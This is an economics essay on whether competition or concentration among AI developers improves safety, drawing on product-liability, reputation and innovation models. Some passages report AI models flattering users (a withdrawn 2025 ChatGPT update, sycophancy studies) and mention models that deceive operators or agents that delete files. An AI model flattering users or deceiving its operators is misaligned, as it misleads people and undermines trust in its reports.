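Competition changes which buyers are marginal. A hospital that would pay almost anything for an AI assistant has no influence on a monopolist, but it becomes a marginal buyer when it can choose between two assistants, because either developer could lose its business. This is probably the best reason to expect competition to improve quality, but it applies only to features that buyers can judge.

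### When market structure makes no difference

*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) begins with a standard model in which market structure has no effect on safety, then shows how easily that result fails. Let c(x) be the cost of producing one unit when the firm takes care x, and let h(x) be the buyer's expected harm from that unit. More care raises c and lowers h. If the law makes the firm pay for accidents, each unit costs it c(x) + h(x). If the law does not, informed buyers subtract h(x) from what they will pay, so the firm bears the cost of the harm through a lower price. In both cases, the firm chooses the x that minimizes c(x) + h(x).

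For example, if $2 of extra testing per unit lowers expected harm from $5 to $1, every firm does the testing, because it saves $4 for $2. The calculation doesn't depend on how many units the firm sells or how many competitors it has. A monopolist sells too few units, but each is as safe as it should be. Spence's problem doesn't arise because a reduction in harm is worth the same to every buyer, so the marginal buyer values it as much as the average buyer does.

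The result holds only if buyers can see how much care the firm takes, all the harm falls on buyers, and the harm rises in proportion to use. Daughety and Reinganum note that the firm would take no care at all if buyers couldn't see its level of care and it weren't liable.

Daughety and Reinganum drop the assumption of proportionality by supposing that expected harm from a firm's product is h(x) × q², where q is the amount consumed, so that doubling consumption quadruples the harm. A firm that must pay for this harm takes care up to the point where

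−h′(x) × q = c′(x)

The right side is the cost per unit of slightly more care. The left side is the harm per unit that this care prevents, and it grows with q. When more firms enter, each sells less, so each takes less care. The reduction in care isn't wholly bad, because buyers now spread their consumption over more firms and so run only a small risk from any one of them. A planner who wanted the best outcome for everyone would also reduce care per firm as the number of firms grew, but would always choose more care than liable firms do.

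If harms add up across firms, as mercury does in someone who eats several kinds of fish, spreading consumption among more firms leaves total expected harm unchanged. If each firm also has fixed costs, society does better with a single producer whose price or output the government regulates. Ordinary liability rules fail too, and Daughety and Reinganum propose charging each firm its share of the harm multiplied by 2n/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. With three firms, the multiplier is 1.5. Some harms from AI may accumulate in the same way. For example, someone who stops checking facts while using one chatbot probably won't start again after switching to another.

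Their other change concerns safety that a firm must pay for before it sells anything, such as the design of an airbag. Safety training for an AI model is mostly of this kind. The more customers a monopolist has, the more such safety it buys, because one payment protects them all. If a $50 million programme reduces expected harm by $1 per user, and users pay for the reduction through the price, a developer with 100 million users will fund it. If three developers had 33 million users each, none would fund it unless it also won them customers from the others. Splitting a large developer could therefore reduce this kind of safety even if buyers understood and valued it perfectly.

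### Why a firm keeps its promises

When buyers learn about quality only after paying, the seller is tempted to promise a good product and deliver a cheaper one. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that if no court can enforce the promise, the firm will keep it only if it earns enough on future sales to make losing its customers expensive. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1983, Shapiro (1980) derives this condition for a firm that sells one unit per period.

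Let p be the price, c_H the cost of a high-quality unit, c_L the cost of a low-quality unit and r the interest rate per period. Customers who receive low quality never come back. An honest firm earns p − c_H now and the same amount in every later period. A steady payment that starts next period is worth 1/r times its size today, so honesty is worth

(p − c_H) + (p − c_H) / r

A firm that cheats earns p − c_L once and then closes. Honesty pays at least as well if

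(p − c_H) + (p − c_H) / r ≥ p − c_L

Subtracting p − c_H from both sides leaves the reputation condition:

(p − c_H) / r ≥ c_H − c_L

The left side is the present value of the profits the firm would lose. The right side is what it saves by cutting quality once.

If high quality costs $10, low quality costs $6 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, the firm must earn at least 20 cents on each sale, so the price must be at least $10.20. At $10, the price under textbook competition, the firm has no future profits to protect, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the low-quality price, so the better product disappears from the market even though they would gladly have paid its cost.

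Twenty cents is a small premium, but it is enough only if customers always notice a cut in quality. Shapiro points out that some features are hard to detect even after purchase, and gives safety as the example. If customers notice a cut with probability d, the interest rate in the condition becomes r/d. With a one-in-twenty chance of detection, a firm whose product costs $10 to make needs a margin of $4 and a price of $14. If only an accident would reveal the cut, and the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the margin has to be $200. For a pure credence attribute, d is zero, so no price is high enough to deter the firm from cutting quality.

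With detection included, the reputation condition is the same as the no-gambling condition for banks, except that customers rather than a regulator end the firm's profits. The saving from cutting quality corresponds to the extra profit from gambling, the chance that customers notice to the chance that the gamble fails, and lost future sales to franchise value. Treating AI safety as quality rather than risk control therefore need not reverse the conclusion people draw from banking. If new rivals push prices towards cost, they weaken the motive for quality, just as competition for deposits weakened the motive for prudence.

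Quality does not require a small number of firms. In Klein and Leffler's model, anyone can enter the market, yet the price stays above the cost of production because buyers expect a firm that charges too little to cut quality. Entrants compete instead by spending money on things they can't resell, such as an expensive sign, until this uses up the extra profit. A firm that earns 20 cents on each of a million units a year could put $4 million into its brand and make only a normal return. It would then have no extra profit left, but it would still lose the $4 million if its customers left.

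Production equipment can serve the same purpose if it has little resale value. An AI developer's training costs may qualify, since nobody will pay much for a model that customers have stopped trusting, whereas the developer could soon resell its chips. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, also found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality when buyers can't judge quality perfectly even after using the product. But high costs give a firm a reason to maintain quality only if it expects its prices to cover them, and in late 2024 the leading developers' prices seem to have barely covered the cost of running their models.

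The reputation condition also assumes that the firm will go on selling indefinitely. If everyone knows which period is the last, the firm will cheat in it because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers will then refuse to pay for high quality in that period, and the same reasoning applies to the period before it, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler add that quality can survive if buyers know that the firm will close some day but not when. A developer that believes its next model will decide who wins the whole market may be in nearly the same position as a firm with a known final period.

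### How rivals can undermine or support quality

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers turn down bargains because they take a low price as a sign of low quality. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows that rational buyers will sometimes accept the bargain, which can cause quality to collapse.

With the same product, suppose every firm charges $10.20 and has 100 customers. One firm cuts its price to $10.10 for a single year and attracts ten new customers, who stay. It earns $11 that year instead of $20, but the new customers then bring in an extra $2 every year, which is worth $40 today. The firm's promise of high quality is as believable at the lower price, because cheating would still save it $4 on each unit and lose it all its future sales at $10.20. Buyers therefore accept the offer. But every firm can do this, and if they all do, none can count on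 the $10.20 that made honesty worthwhile.

Kranton finds that no stable high-quality outcome exists if a price cut wins enough lasting customers to pay for itself and doesn't leave the firm with unusually many customers this year compared with what it expects later. The second condition matters because a firm with a temporary surge of customers would profit from cheating them. The danger is therefore greatest where customers follow a low price and then stay. AI developers that sell subscriptions cheaply to build a loyal user base seem to be betting on such customers.

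Firms can avoid the collapse if something keeps them from undercutting one another. Kranton thinks that guilds and professional associations may have done this. Textile guilds in Florence forbade members to mix linen thread with wool, and guilds also limited members' working hours and the number of apprentices. These rules protected both quality and members' incomes, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to the guilds. For the same reason, AI companies that agreed to stop undercutting one another would have difficulty persuading an antitrust authority that they were doing it for safety.

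Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, gives rivals a more useful role. In his model, a careful firm sometimes delivers a bad product through bad luck, so customers never learn for certain how hard a firm is trying. The economist Bengt Holmström had already identified the problem this creates for a monopolist. Suppose the monopolist always takes care. After years of mostly good results, customers become convinced that it is careful and put any failure down to luck. A failure then hardly affects what they will pay, so the firm can take less care. Customers can work this out too, so they no longer have reason to expect that the monopolist will always be careful.

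When a firm has rivals, its reputation with customers matters only relative to theirs. In the outcome that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad experience, so even a firm with an excellent record has to keep trying. This also drives out firms that did nothing wrong. If a careful firm has a 95 per cent chance of success in each period, only about 60 per cent of careful firms will still be in business after ten periods.

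Kranton and Hörner disagree less than they appear to. Firms in Hörner's model, like those in Kranton's, need later profits. New firms charge little, which keeps out anyone hoping to make quick money and disappear, and the survivors eventually charge a premium. Customers reject a further price cut because they correctly expect the firm that makes it to stop trying. Competition supports quality in Hörner's model by giving disappointed customers other firms to switch to, and undermines it in Kranton's by eroding the profit on customers who stay. A change in the AI market could easily have both effects. For example, rules that made it simpler to move a company's data from one model to another would strengthen customers' threat to leave, but might also start a price war.

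Hörner's mechanism depends on customers noticing failures. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice and can move to another developer. If the developer has neglected to protect its weights, the customer probably won't find out until someone steals them, so the option of leaving does little good.

### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Tsoy applies this kind of reasoning to AI directly, with competing travel agencies that buy access to one provider's model and bear the cost of any accidents. Events happen in this order:

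1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so it is easiest to begin at the end. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from the other agencies. When it decides how much data to add, it counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole only sees them move from one agency to another. Each agency therefore collects more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. It follows from Tsoy's formulas that an agency's own gain from a small cost reduction exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

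(2 + s(m − 2)) / (2 − s)

where m is the number of agencies and s is how close their services are to being substitutes, from 0 to 1. At s = 2/3 the factor is 1.5 with two agencies and 3 with five. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of data, the agencies aim for about 22 per cent more data than is best for industry profit in the first case and 73 per cent more in the second.

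This doesn't mean that they collect too much for everybody else. If we also count travellers' gains from lower prices, two agencies with s = 2/3 collect too little data and five collect slightly too much. That comparison leaves out any uncompensated harm to travellers from accidents. It also doesn't measure the absolute amount of data, which can fall when more agencies enter.

The provider has different incentives because, in the main model, it loses no reputation and pays no damages when something goes wrong. It benefits from safety only by charging higher fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose some extra data would be worth $10,000 to each of ten agencies and would cost the provider $70,000. If the provider gets half of the $100,000 gain, it will not spend $70,000 to earn $50,000, although collecting the data would make the provider and agencies $30,000 better off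 in total. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider more, but each bargains separately. Competition among the agencies also makes each of them value safety more than the industry as a whole does, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

In the model, the provider invests more when it charges agencies a flat subscription than when it charges a fee for each token. A fee for each token raises an agency's cost for every customer it serves, so the agency loses business to its rivals and resists the fee more strongly. A subscription avoids this, so the provider can capture more of the value of safety. Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability for accidents has no effect, because it passes the cost back to them in higher fees. Additional liability can increase investment if data prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes the whole business less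 profitable.

Tsoy only sketches the case with several providers, which is the important one for the question of breaking up AI developers. He argues that competition would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided that agencies found switching difficult enough for providers to stay in business. That seems too strong, because a provider's reward for collecting safety data grows with the number of agencies that use its model. If two providers shared ten agencies, each would probably collect less data than a single provider serving all ten. The agencies might make up the difference with their own data, but they would then pay several times for work that one provider could have done once.

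Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The accidents in his model are frequent, fairly small errors, and their number falls predictably as data accumulate. A rare disaster that hurts people with no connection to the travel agency wouldn't be counted in anyone's costs.

### Airlines and hospitals

Airlines and hospitals provide evidence from markets where the buyer bears most of the harm. Kranton reviews several studies, including Nancy Rose's 1990 study of American airlines, which found that more profitable airlines were safer. The relationship was strongest among small carriers and particularly clear in incident records from 1981 to 1986, after deregulation.

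The reputation condition predicts this, since an airline that expects little profit has little to lose. A simpler explanation is that an airline short of cash delays maintenance because it can't afford it. Neither explanation implies that there should be fewer airlines, since an efficient one can be profitable even in a crowded market.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, found that competition improved safety in English hospitals. In 2006 the government began to let patients choose where to be treated, with public funds following the patient, so hospitals with others nearby now had to worry about losing patients. After the change, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Patients there also had shorter stays, and the hospitals did not spend more. One of the main measures was deaths after heart attacks. People having a heart attack rarely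 compare hospitals, so this measure reflects how well a hospital was run in general.

The government fixed the prices these hospitals received, so they could compete for patients only on quality, and competition could not reduce their payment per patient. The reform therefore gave patients the option of leaving that Hörner describes, without the price war that Kranton describes. The National Health Service also provides an opposite example. Kranton cites McMaster (1995), who found that quality suffered when competitive bidding was introduced for some British health services.

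The airline and health studies suggest that competition improves safety more when firms cannot compete on price. AI developers competed fiercely on price in late 2024, so the hospital result is a poor guide to what would happen if a government split a large AI company into smaller ones that could undercut one another.

### Whether AI buyers pay for safety

Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems. Safety is product quality only if customers reward it, and this race could happen without that, for example if developers copied one another's policies to satisfy governments or attract staff. METR found common elements in developers' safety policies, which is some evidence of copying.

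The evidence that business customers pay for safety is suggestive at best. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated from a survey of companies that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use, with 32 per cent of the market against 25 per cent. Anthropic's known interest in safety was clearly not driving business customers away. However, the companies surveyed chose models mainly for their performance, and Anthropic's were especially good at writing code. Showing that businesses pay for safety itself would require evidence that they choose the safer of two equally capable models when it costs more.

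Performance and safety also overlap. A company that wants an agent to follow instructions and leave its database intact is buying some safety along with performance. It has much less reason to pay for measures that protect strangers, and some customers object to them. In early 2026, Anthropic's restrictions made its product worse for the US Department of Defense, which declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

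Experiments on individual users give more direct evidence, and it is discouraging. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, so this preference can affect the product. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025), about 1,600 people either discussed personal conflicts with AI models or read the models' advice. Flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

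This is worse than a credence attribute, which buyers won't pay for because they cannot judge it. These users noticed the difference and preferred the answer that was worse for them. Hörner's customers keep firms honest by leaving after a bad experience, but being flattered feels like a good experience to a user who enjoys it. Competition would then pressure a developer to flatter more.

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Some of its expert testers had felt that the update was slightly off, but users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after public complaints that show users can object to flattery once it becomes obvious. Milder flattery might have drawn no complaints and kept the update's good ratings, and a developer that removed it would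 have been spending money to make its product less popular.

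## Safety spending as research

Money that a developer spends on inventing a reliable safety test is research, because it produces knowledge that people can use again. A reliable test for flattery, for example, would have helped OpenAI in April 2025 and stayed useful for every later model. Other developers could have used it too, if OpenAI had told them how it worked. Running the finished test on next month's model is a different kind of expense, although the same staff may invent the test and run it.

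### What counts as research

Governments want to know how much research their economies do, so statisticians have had to draw this line for decades. The usual guide is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which comes from an organisation of mostly rich countries. An activity counts as research and development only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- novel: it aims at findings that are new to the industry, so copying a rival's method doesn't count
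- creative: it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes
- uncertain: nobody can say in advance exactly what it will find, or how much time and money it will take
- systematic: the organisation plans it, budgets for it and keeps records
- transferable or reproducible: other people could use the results or repeat the work

The examples in the OECD's manual are easier to apply than its criteria. A special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug counts as research, unlike a routine blood test. Inventing an encryption technique also counts, but using a standard one does not. The OECD excludes routine compliance with regulations and routine tests, even when researchers carry out the tests.

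Interpretability work and inventing new methods of safety training easily meet all five criteria. Running a known set of attacks against each new model is closer to the routine blood test. Designing the detectors in OpenAI's monitoring system was probably research, but the computing power they use every day is not.

Red-teaming before release is harder to classify. Testing a prototype counts as research and development as long as the main aim is to improve it further, but not once the design has passed testing. By that standard, red-teaming that sends a model back for more training probably counts, while the same exercise as a final check does not. Accountants and tax authorities have their own definitions, so they may classify it differently.

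The criteria have little to do with how safe a developer is. A developer that carefully adopted every safety method its rivals had published could be very safe without doing any research. Research also does not have to benefit anyone else. A firm can keep its results secret and still meet the last criterion if it records them for its own researchers.

### Who gains more from a discovery

Suppose a discovery would raise its owner's profit to $15 million. A monopolist that already earns $10 million would gain only $5 million, while a firm that earns nothing would gain the full $15 million. If the research costs $8 million, the monopolist won't do it and the other firm will. Arrow (1962) used this reasoning in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* to argue that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's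 new profit partly replaces profit it already earns.

Arrow showed that the monopolist also gains less from small improvements, because it keeps its price high by selling less and so has fewer units on which to save money. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would. A tiny saving per unit is then worth about half as much to the monopolist as to an inventor who can license the improvement to the whole competitive industry.

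The argument is weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's (2006) survey of the field, points out that a monopolist can sell the old product beside the new one and charge different customers different prices. An AI developer does this when it keeps an older model on sale at a discount. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the monopolist can then have the larger incentive.

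Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the incumbent, the firm already in the market, would earn $15 million if it made the discovery first. If an entrant made it first, the entrant would earn $6 million and the incumbent $4 million. The incumbent stands to lose $11 million and the entrant to gain only $6 million, so the incumbent is willing to spend more on the discovery. The gap arises because competition would reduce the two firms' combined earnings to $10 million, $5 million less than a monopolist would earn.

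This works like an auction, and Gilbert lists the conditions it needs. The firm that spends most must be almost certain to win, a patent must block every other way into the market, and the entrant must be unable to make a deal with the incumbent. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the result can fail to hold when discovery is uncertain. If the new technology is so good that its owner takes the whole market, the incumbent and the entrant each have $15 million at stake. Until one of them succeeds, though, the incumbent keeps earning its $10 million, so it has less reason to hurry. But when the old technology remains a close substitute, an incumbent may still invest more than twice as fast as an entrant.

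Neither argument applies easily to AI safety. A better way of detecting deceptive models doesn't make a developer's current product obsolete, so a monopolist that developed one would lose little of its existing profit. An entrant is also unlikely to take half the market with such a method, so the incumbent has little reason to develop it first. That would change if regulators licensed only models with a particular safeguard and one firm held the patent on it.

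Most safety methods probably have no effective patent protection. For methods that anyone may invent independently and use, Gilbert's survey tends toward the opposite conclusion from Arrow's, because each additional rival usually reduces the output to which a firm can apply its own discovery, and so reduces its reward for making one.

### Large firms and the inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that the trail of progress led to "the doors of the large concerns". He thought that large firms had more reason to invest in research and more money for it, and that firms needed the hope of some temporary market power as a reward. In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) judged that the point about money had become much weaker, because small firms can now raise venture capital. OpenAI, for example, could raise money from investors while it seemed to be earning little rent.

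Schumpeter's claim about size has some support. *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025) reports on a study that combined 655 estimates from 95 earlier studies and found that larger firms innovated more on average. Its publisher, ITIF, is a think tank that opposes the view that big firms are bad. The study's finding doesn't show that merging firms would increase innovation. According to a survey by Wesley Cohen that Shapiro cites, research spending typically rises in proportion to a firm's size, while the number of innovations rises more slowly. Two firms of half the size would then spend as much between them and produce more innovations. Cohen also found that larger firms devote more of their research to incremental improvements and production methods.

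Competition might also help up to a point and then do harm. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn $8 million each, and either would earn $15 million if it pulled ahead, a gain of $7 million. If fiercer competition cuts the profit of level firms to $3 million and the leader's to $13 million, the gain from pulling ahead rises to $10 million, because level firms lose more profit than the leader does. A firm that has fallen behind earns $1 million and would earn $8 million by catching up, also a gain of $7 million. Under fiercer competition it would earn only $3 million by catching up, so the gain shrinks to $2 million and the firm may give up.

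Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model on these two effects and compared its predictions with data on 311 London-listed companies in seventeen industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation followed an upside-down U, rising with competition until margins fell to about 5 per cent of sales and then declining.

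Since successful innovation can change how competitive an industry is, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market, and found that the curve kept its shape. Their evidence has a serious gap on spending, however. When they used research spending in place of patents, the shape was similar but the result wasn't statistically significant, partly because few British firms had to report that spending before 1990.

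*Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) did not find the curve among listed American manufacturers either; the relationship between competition and innovation there was mildly negative. Hashmi suggests that firms in British industries were more evenly matched, so more of them had a reason to innovate to get ahead of their rivals, though the two samples also differ in other ways. Shapiro objects that the industries in the British data are far broader than the markets that matter in a merger case.

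The leading AI developers were very evenly matched in late 2024, which in this model gives them a strong reason to innovate. They would presumably favour innovations that help them pull ahead, and a more capable AI system does that more reliably than a better defence against theft.

### Shapiro's attempt to reconcile them

Shapiro thinks Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. He uses three principles instead of asking how many firms a market should have. Contestability means a firm can win profitable sales, or protect those it has, by offering customers more. Appropriability means the firm can keep enough of the benefit to make the research worthwhile, which rapid imitation prevents. Synergies come from combining assets that work better together. Arrow's newcomer has much to gain because it starts with no sales, but, as Schumpeter argued, it will do the research only if it expects to keep some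 of what it wins.

A short formula expresses the gain from a discovery:

gain = X₀ × ΔM + M₀ × ΔX + ΔM × ΔX

X₀ is the number of units the firm would sell without the discovery, and M₀ is the profit it would make on each. The discovery raises profit per unit by ΔM and the number of units sold by ΔX. Suppose a developer would sell 10 million subscriptions at a profit of $5 each, and a discovery adds $1 to the profit on each and 2 million subscriptions. The total gain is $22 million, made up of $10 million from the extra $1 on existing subscriptions, $10 million from new subscriptions at the old profit, and $2 million from the extra $1 on each new subscription.

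When customers can't judge a type of safety, ΔX is zero and only the first term remains. The incentive then grows with the firm's existing sales, as it does for safety training that protects every user at once, so this research fits Schumpeter's view. Research into reliability that customers can see fits Arrow's view better, because a small developer that stops its model from inventing court cases can take customers from a large one.

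A merger can still reduce research, even if a larger firm has more reason to do it. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The commission's chairman said economists had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts there is no general link between market structure and innovation, but thinks authorities should presume harm when the only two firms pursuing a line of research merge, unless the firms show otherwise.

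Separate firms are also more likely than a single firm to try different approaches. Shapiro mentions that Intel found it very difficult to develop two kinds of processor at once. Arrow thought variety was most valuable at the start of a line of research, when nobody knows which approach will work. Interpretability seems to be at roughly that stage. A single large developer might have more reason to fund it than any of five small ones, but might explore fewer ideas than the five would together.

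### Spillovers

Arrow observed that if tests show a metal resists heat, everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits, and so does a researcher who then decides to test related metals. The firm that paid for the tests can't charge all these people. It can't easily sell the finding either, because a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay. Arrow concluded that markets spend too little on research, especially basic research, which is useful mainly for doing more research.

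A firm's research can also hurt other firms by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these losses from the benefits other firms get from the research. They could do this because firms that use similar technology don't always sell similar products. Among the American companies they studied, the benefits far outweighed the losses, and society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that did it. Research by smaller firms did less for society, because those firms tended to work in technological niches.

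Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and covered 1,985 companies. They used the kinds of patents firms held to measure how similar their technologies were, and the industries firms sold in to measure how closely they competed. They estimated that additional research returns 57.7 per cent a year to society and 13.6 per cent to the firm that paid for it.

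The gap is probably wider for AI safety, because these estimates count gains to other companies, while much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people it would otherwise have harmed. But the figures are averages across American industry, and no comparable estimate exists for safety research at AI developers.

Market concentration has an advantage when one developer's safety research also benefits others. Suppose a safety method would cost $30 million to discover and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $100 million to them together, but none would fund it alone. If two of them merged, the method would be worth $40 million to the new firm, which would fund it and could share it with the other three for free. The two could also split the cost without merging, if antitrust law allowed it.

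### Why developers publish some findings and keep others

A developer that makes a discovery has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing a way to train better models helps rivals win its customers, but publishing a way to stop models from deceiving their operators loses it few sales if customers can't tell which developers use the method. The developer may even gain if the method prevents a disaster at a rival that would lead governments to punish the whole industry. Publishing also makes the developer look responsible and may help it recruit researchers.

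This reasoning doesn't cover every safety finding. A developer has good reason to keep a method secret if it visibly reduces errors, because customers will pay for that, or if it also makes the developer's models more capable. A developer may also withhold a new attack for fear that criminals will use it.

Firms that are willing to share their research may still do too little of it. If every developer expects the others to publish, each can wait for their findings. A finding benefits society most when everyone can use it for free, but then nobody earns anything by selling it. Arrow saw no way for a market to avoid this conflict.

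### How much of the published research is about safety

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind since 2023, all published on the companies' websites. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke used these estimates to classify each item as safety or not, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

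The share had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind. It had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. Finke thought Anthropic's product teams might simply have started publishing more.

Readers soon found larger problems with Finke's post. He had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, so his figures for the company were too low. DeepMind freely publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which makes safety look like a small part of its research. One reader pointed out that developers rarely publish work that improves their best models, so counting publications can't show how they divide their effort.

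A count of published papers can greatly misstate how much of a developer's research is on safety. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers who write one paper each, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes all the safety papers but only 10 of the 80 on capability, two thirds of its published papers are about safety, although only a fifth of its researchers work on it. If it then published fewer capability papers, the safety share would rise even if its researchers' work stayed the same.

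Safety's share of the research budget would be more informative. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No leading developer seems to have adopted this target, and developers don't publish the accounts outsiders would need to check whether they meet it.

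OpenAI's record with a smaller promise is discouraging. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 it disbanded the team doing this research, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised share. The computing power OpenAI now uses for monitoring doesn't make up for this, since most of it isn't research under the Frascati criteria.

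A target of a third of the budget would also mean little without an agreed definition of safety research. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on research, including $300 million on safety, and another $800 million on monitoring, security and routine tests. Safety makes up 10 per cent of its research spending. If it moved the $800 million into the research budget and called it safety research, the figure would rise to 29 per cent, close to the target, without any additional research.

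### The amount of research and its direction

A more basic objection to borrowing from this field is that Arrow, Schumpeter and Aghion ask how much firms invent, while AI safety also depends on what they invent. If competition made developers twice as inventive and they put all the extra effort into capability, an economist counting patents would record a success, although the risk might well have grown. We therefore learn very little about safety from knowing that a market structure encourages research, and could even draw the wrong conclusion.

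The objection is right about most of the studies in this section. Economists do have a separate literature on the direction of research, however, and its starting point is that firms move researchers to wherever an additional one earns them most. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of researchers, with x of them on capability and y on safety. Let its gain be

a√x + s√y

where a and s measure how well each kind of research pays. The square roots mean that four times as many researchers produce twice the gain. The developer does best if the share it puts on safety is

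s² / (a² + s²)

If a is 2 and s is 1, a fifth of the researchers work on safety, or 20 out of 100. If tougher competition then raises the reward for capability, so that a is 3, the share falls to a tenth. Even if the developer doubles its staff to 200, it still has 20 people on safety, while the number on capability rises from 80 to 180.

Competition could also raise s, for instance if business customers began to choose models by how rarely they failed. The share depends on which reward rises faster and on whether researchers and chips are scarce. If the developer could hire as many researchers as it wanted at the going wage, a higher reward for capability would not reduce the number working on safety, because each group would grow until another researcher was no longer worth the wage.

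Evidence from the car industry supports the general idea. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, compared patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars with those for petrol and diesel engines. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Fuel prices changed the direction of their research, but the study did not test what happens when an industry has more or fewer firms.

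*The Direction of Innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) presents a model in which firms racing one another favour easy projects over harder, more valuable ones, because a rival may finish first. Some safety research is quick, such as fixing a known way of getting round a filter. Explaining how a large model reaches its decisions will probably take years, so racing developers would tend to put it off. If AI developers behave this way, more competition could increase total research but reduce the safety research that takes longest.

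The car companies that already had many petrol and diesel patents also tended to keep producing more of them, presumably because they had the engineers and knowledge for that work. Similarly, an AI developer that has spent years hiring people to make its models more capable may find it easier to make its next capability discovery than its first serious safety discovery. A later change in the number of its rivals would not quickly undo that advantage.

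## Delay and harm to outsiders: costs outside the three categories

The three categories cover a developer's private return fairly well, but they leave out two things. First, some spending mainly protects people who will never deal with the developer, so the firm's calculation omits most of its benefit. Second, the categories don't capture how the cost of delaying a release depends on competition. The benefits of delay do fit the categories, since it can prevent a ruinous accident, improve the product or give researchers time to learn something. But a month's delay can cost a different amount depending on how many competitors the developer has, while a $100 million testing programme costs the same with ten competitors or none.

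### Spending that protects outsiders

Pollution control is the closest comparison. A $2 million filter on a factory chimney might prevent $10 million of health damage in a nearby town. If nobody can make the owner pay for that damage, the filter earns the owner nothing, whether the factory is a monopoly or has ten competitors. A monopolist may pollute less in total because it produces less, but it has no more reason to buy the filter.

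Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and people's autonomy. Malfunctions often hurt the customer, so a developer can expect buyers to pay to prevent some of them. Malicious use mostly hurts other people, such as the victims of scams and blackmail. Systemic harm may have no identifiable victim or culprit. For example, if translators' wages fall because many companies use AI, no translator can tell how much of her loss each developer caused.

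A developer's motive to prevent harm to outsiders depends on the harm's form as well as its size. If criminals use a model to steal $20 each from a million people, the victims lose $20 million, but each has little reason to sue and few will know that AI was involved. If an AI agent does $20 million of damage to one hospital, the developer can expect a lawsuit and bad publicity, which are likely to cost it much more than the thefts would.

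Developers may take some dangers to outsiders seriously because those dangers also threaten the company. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards are partly risk control, since an epidemic traced to a company's model could put the company out of business. Fraud against thousands of strangers does not threaten the company's survival in the same way.

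The comparison with pollution understates how hard it is to measure the harm AI causes to outsiders. An inspector can measure smoke at the chimney, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are. It is also harder to say how much of the harm the developer caused, because a criminal commits the act.

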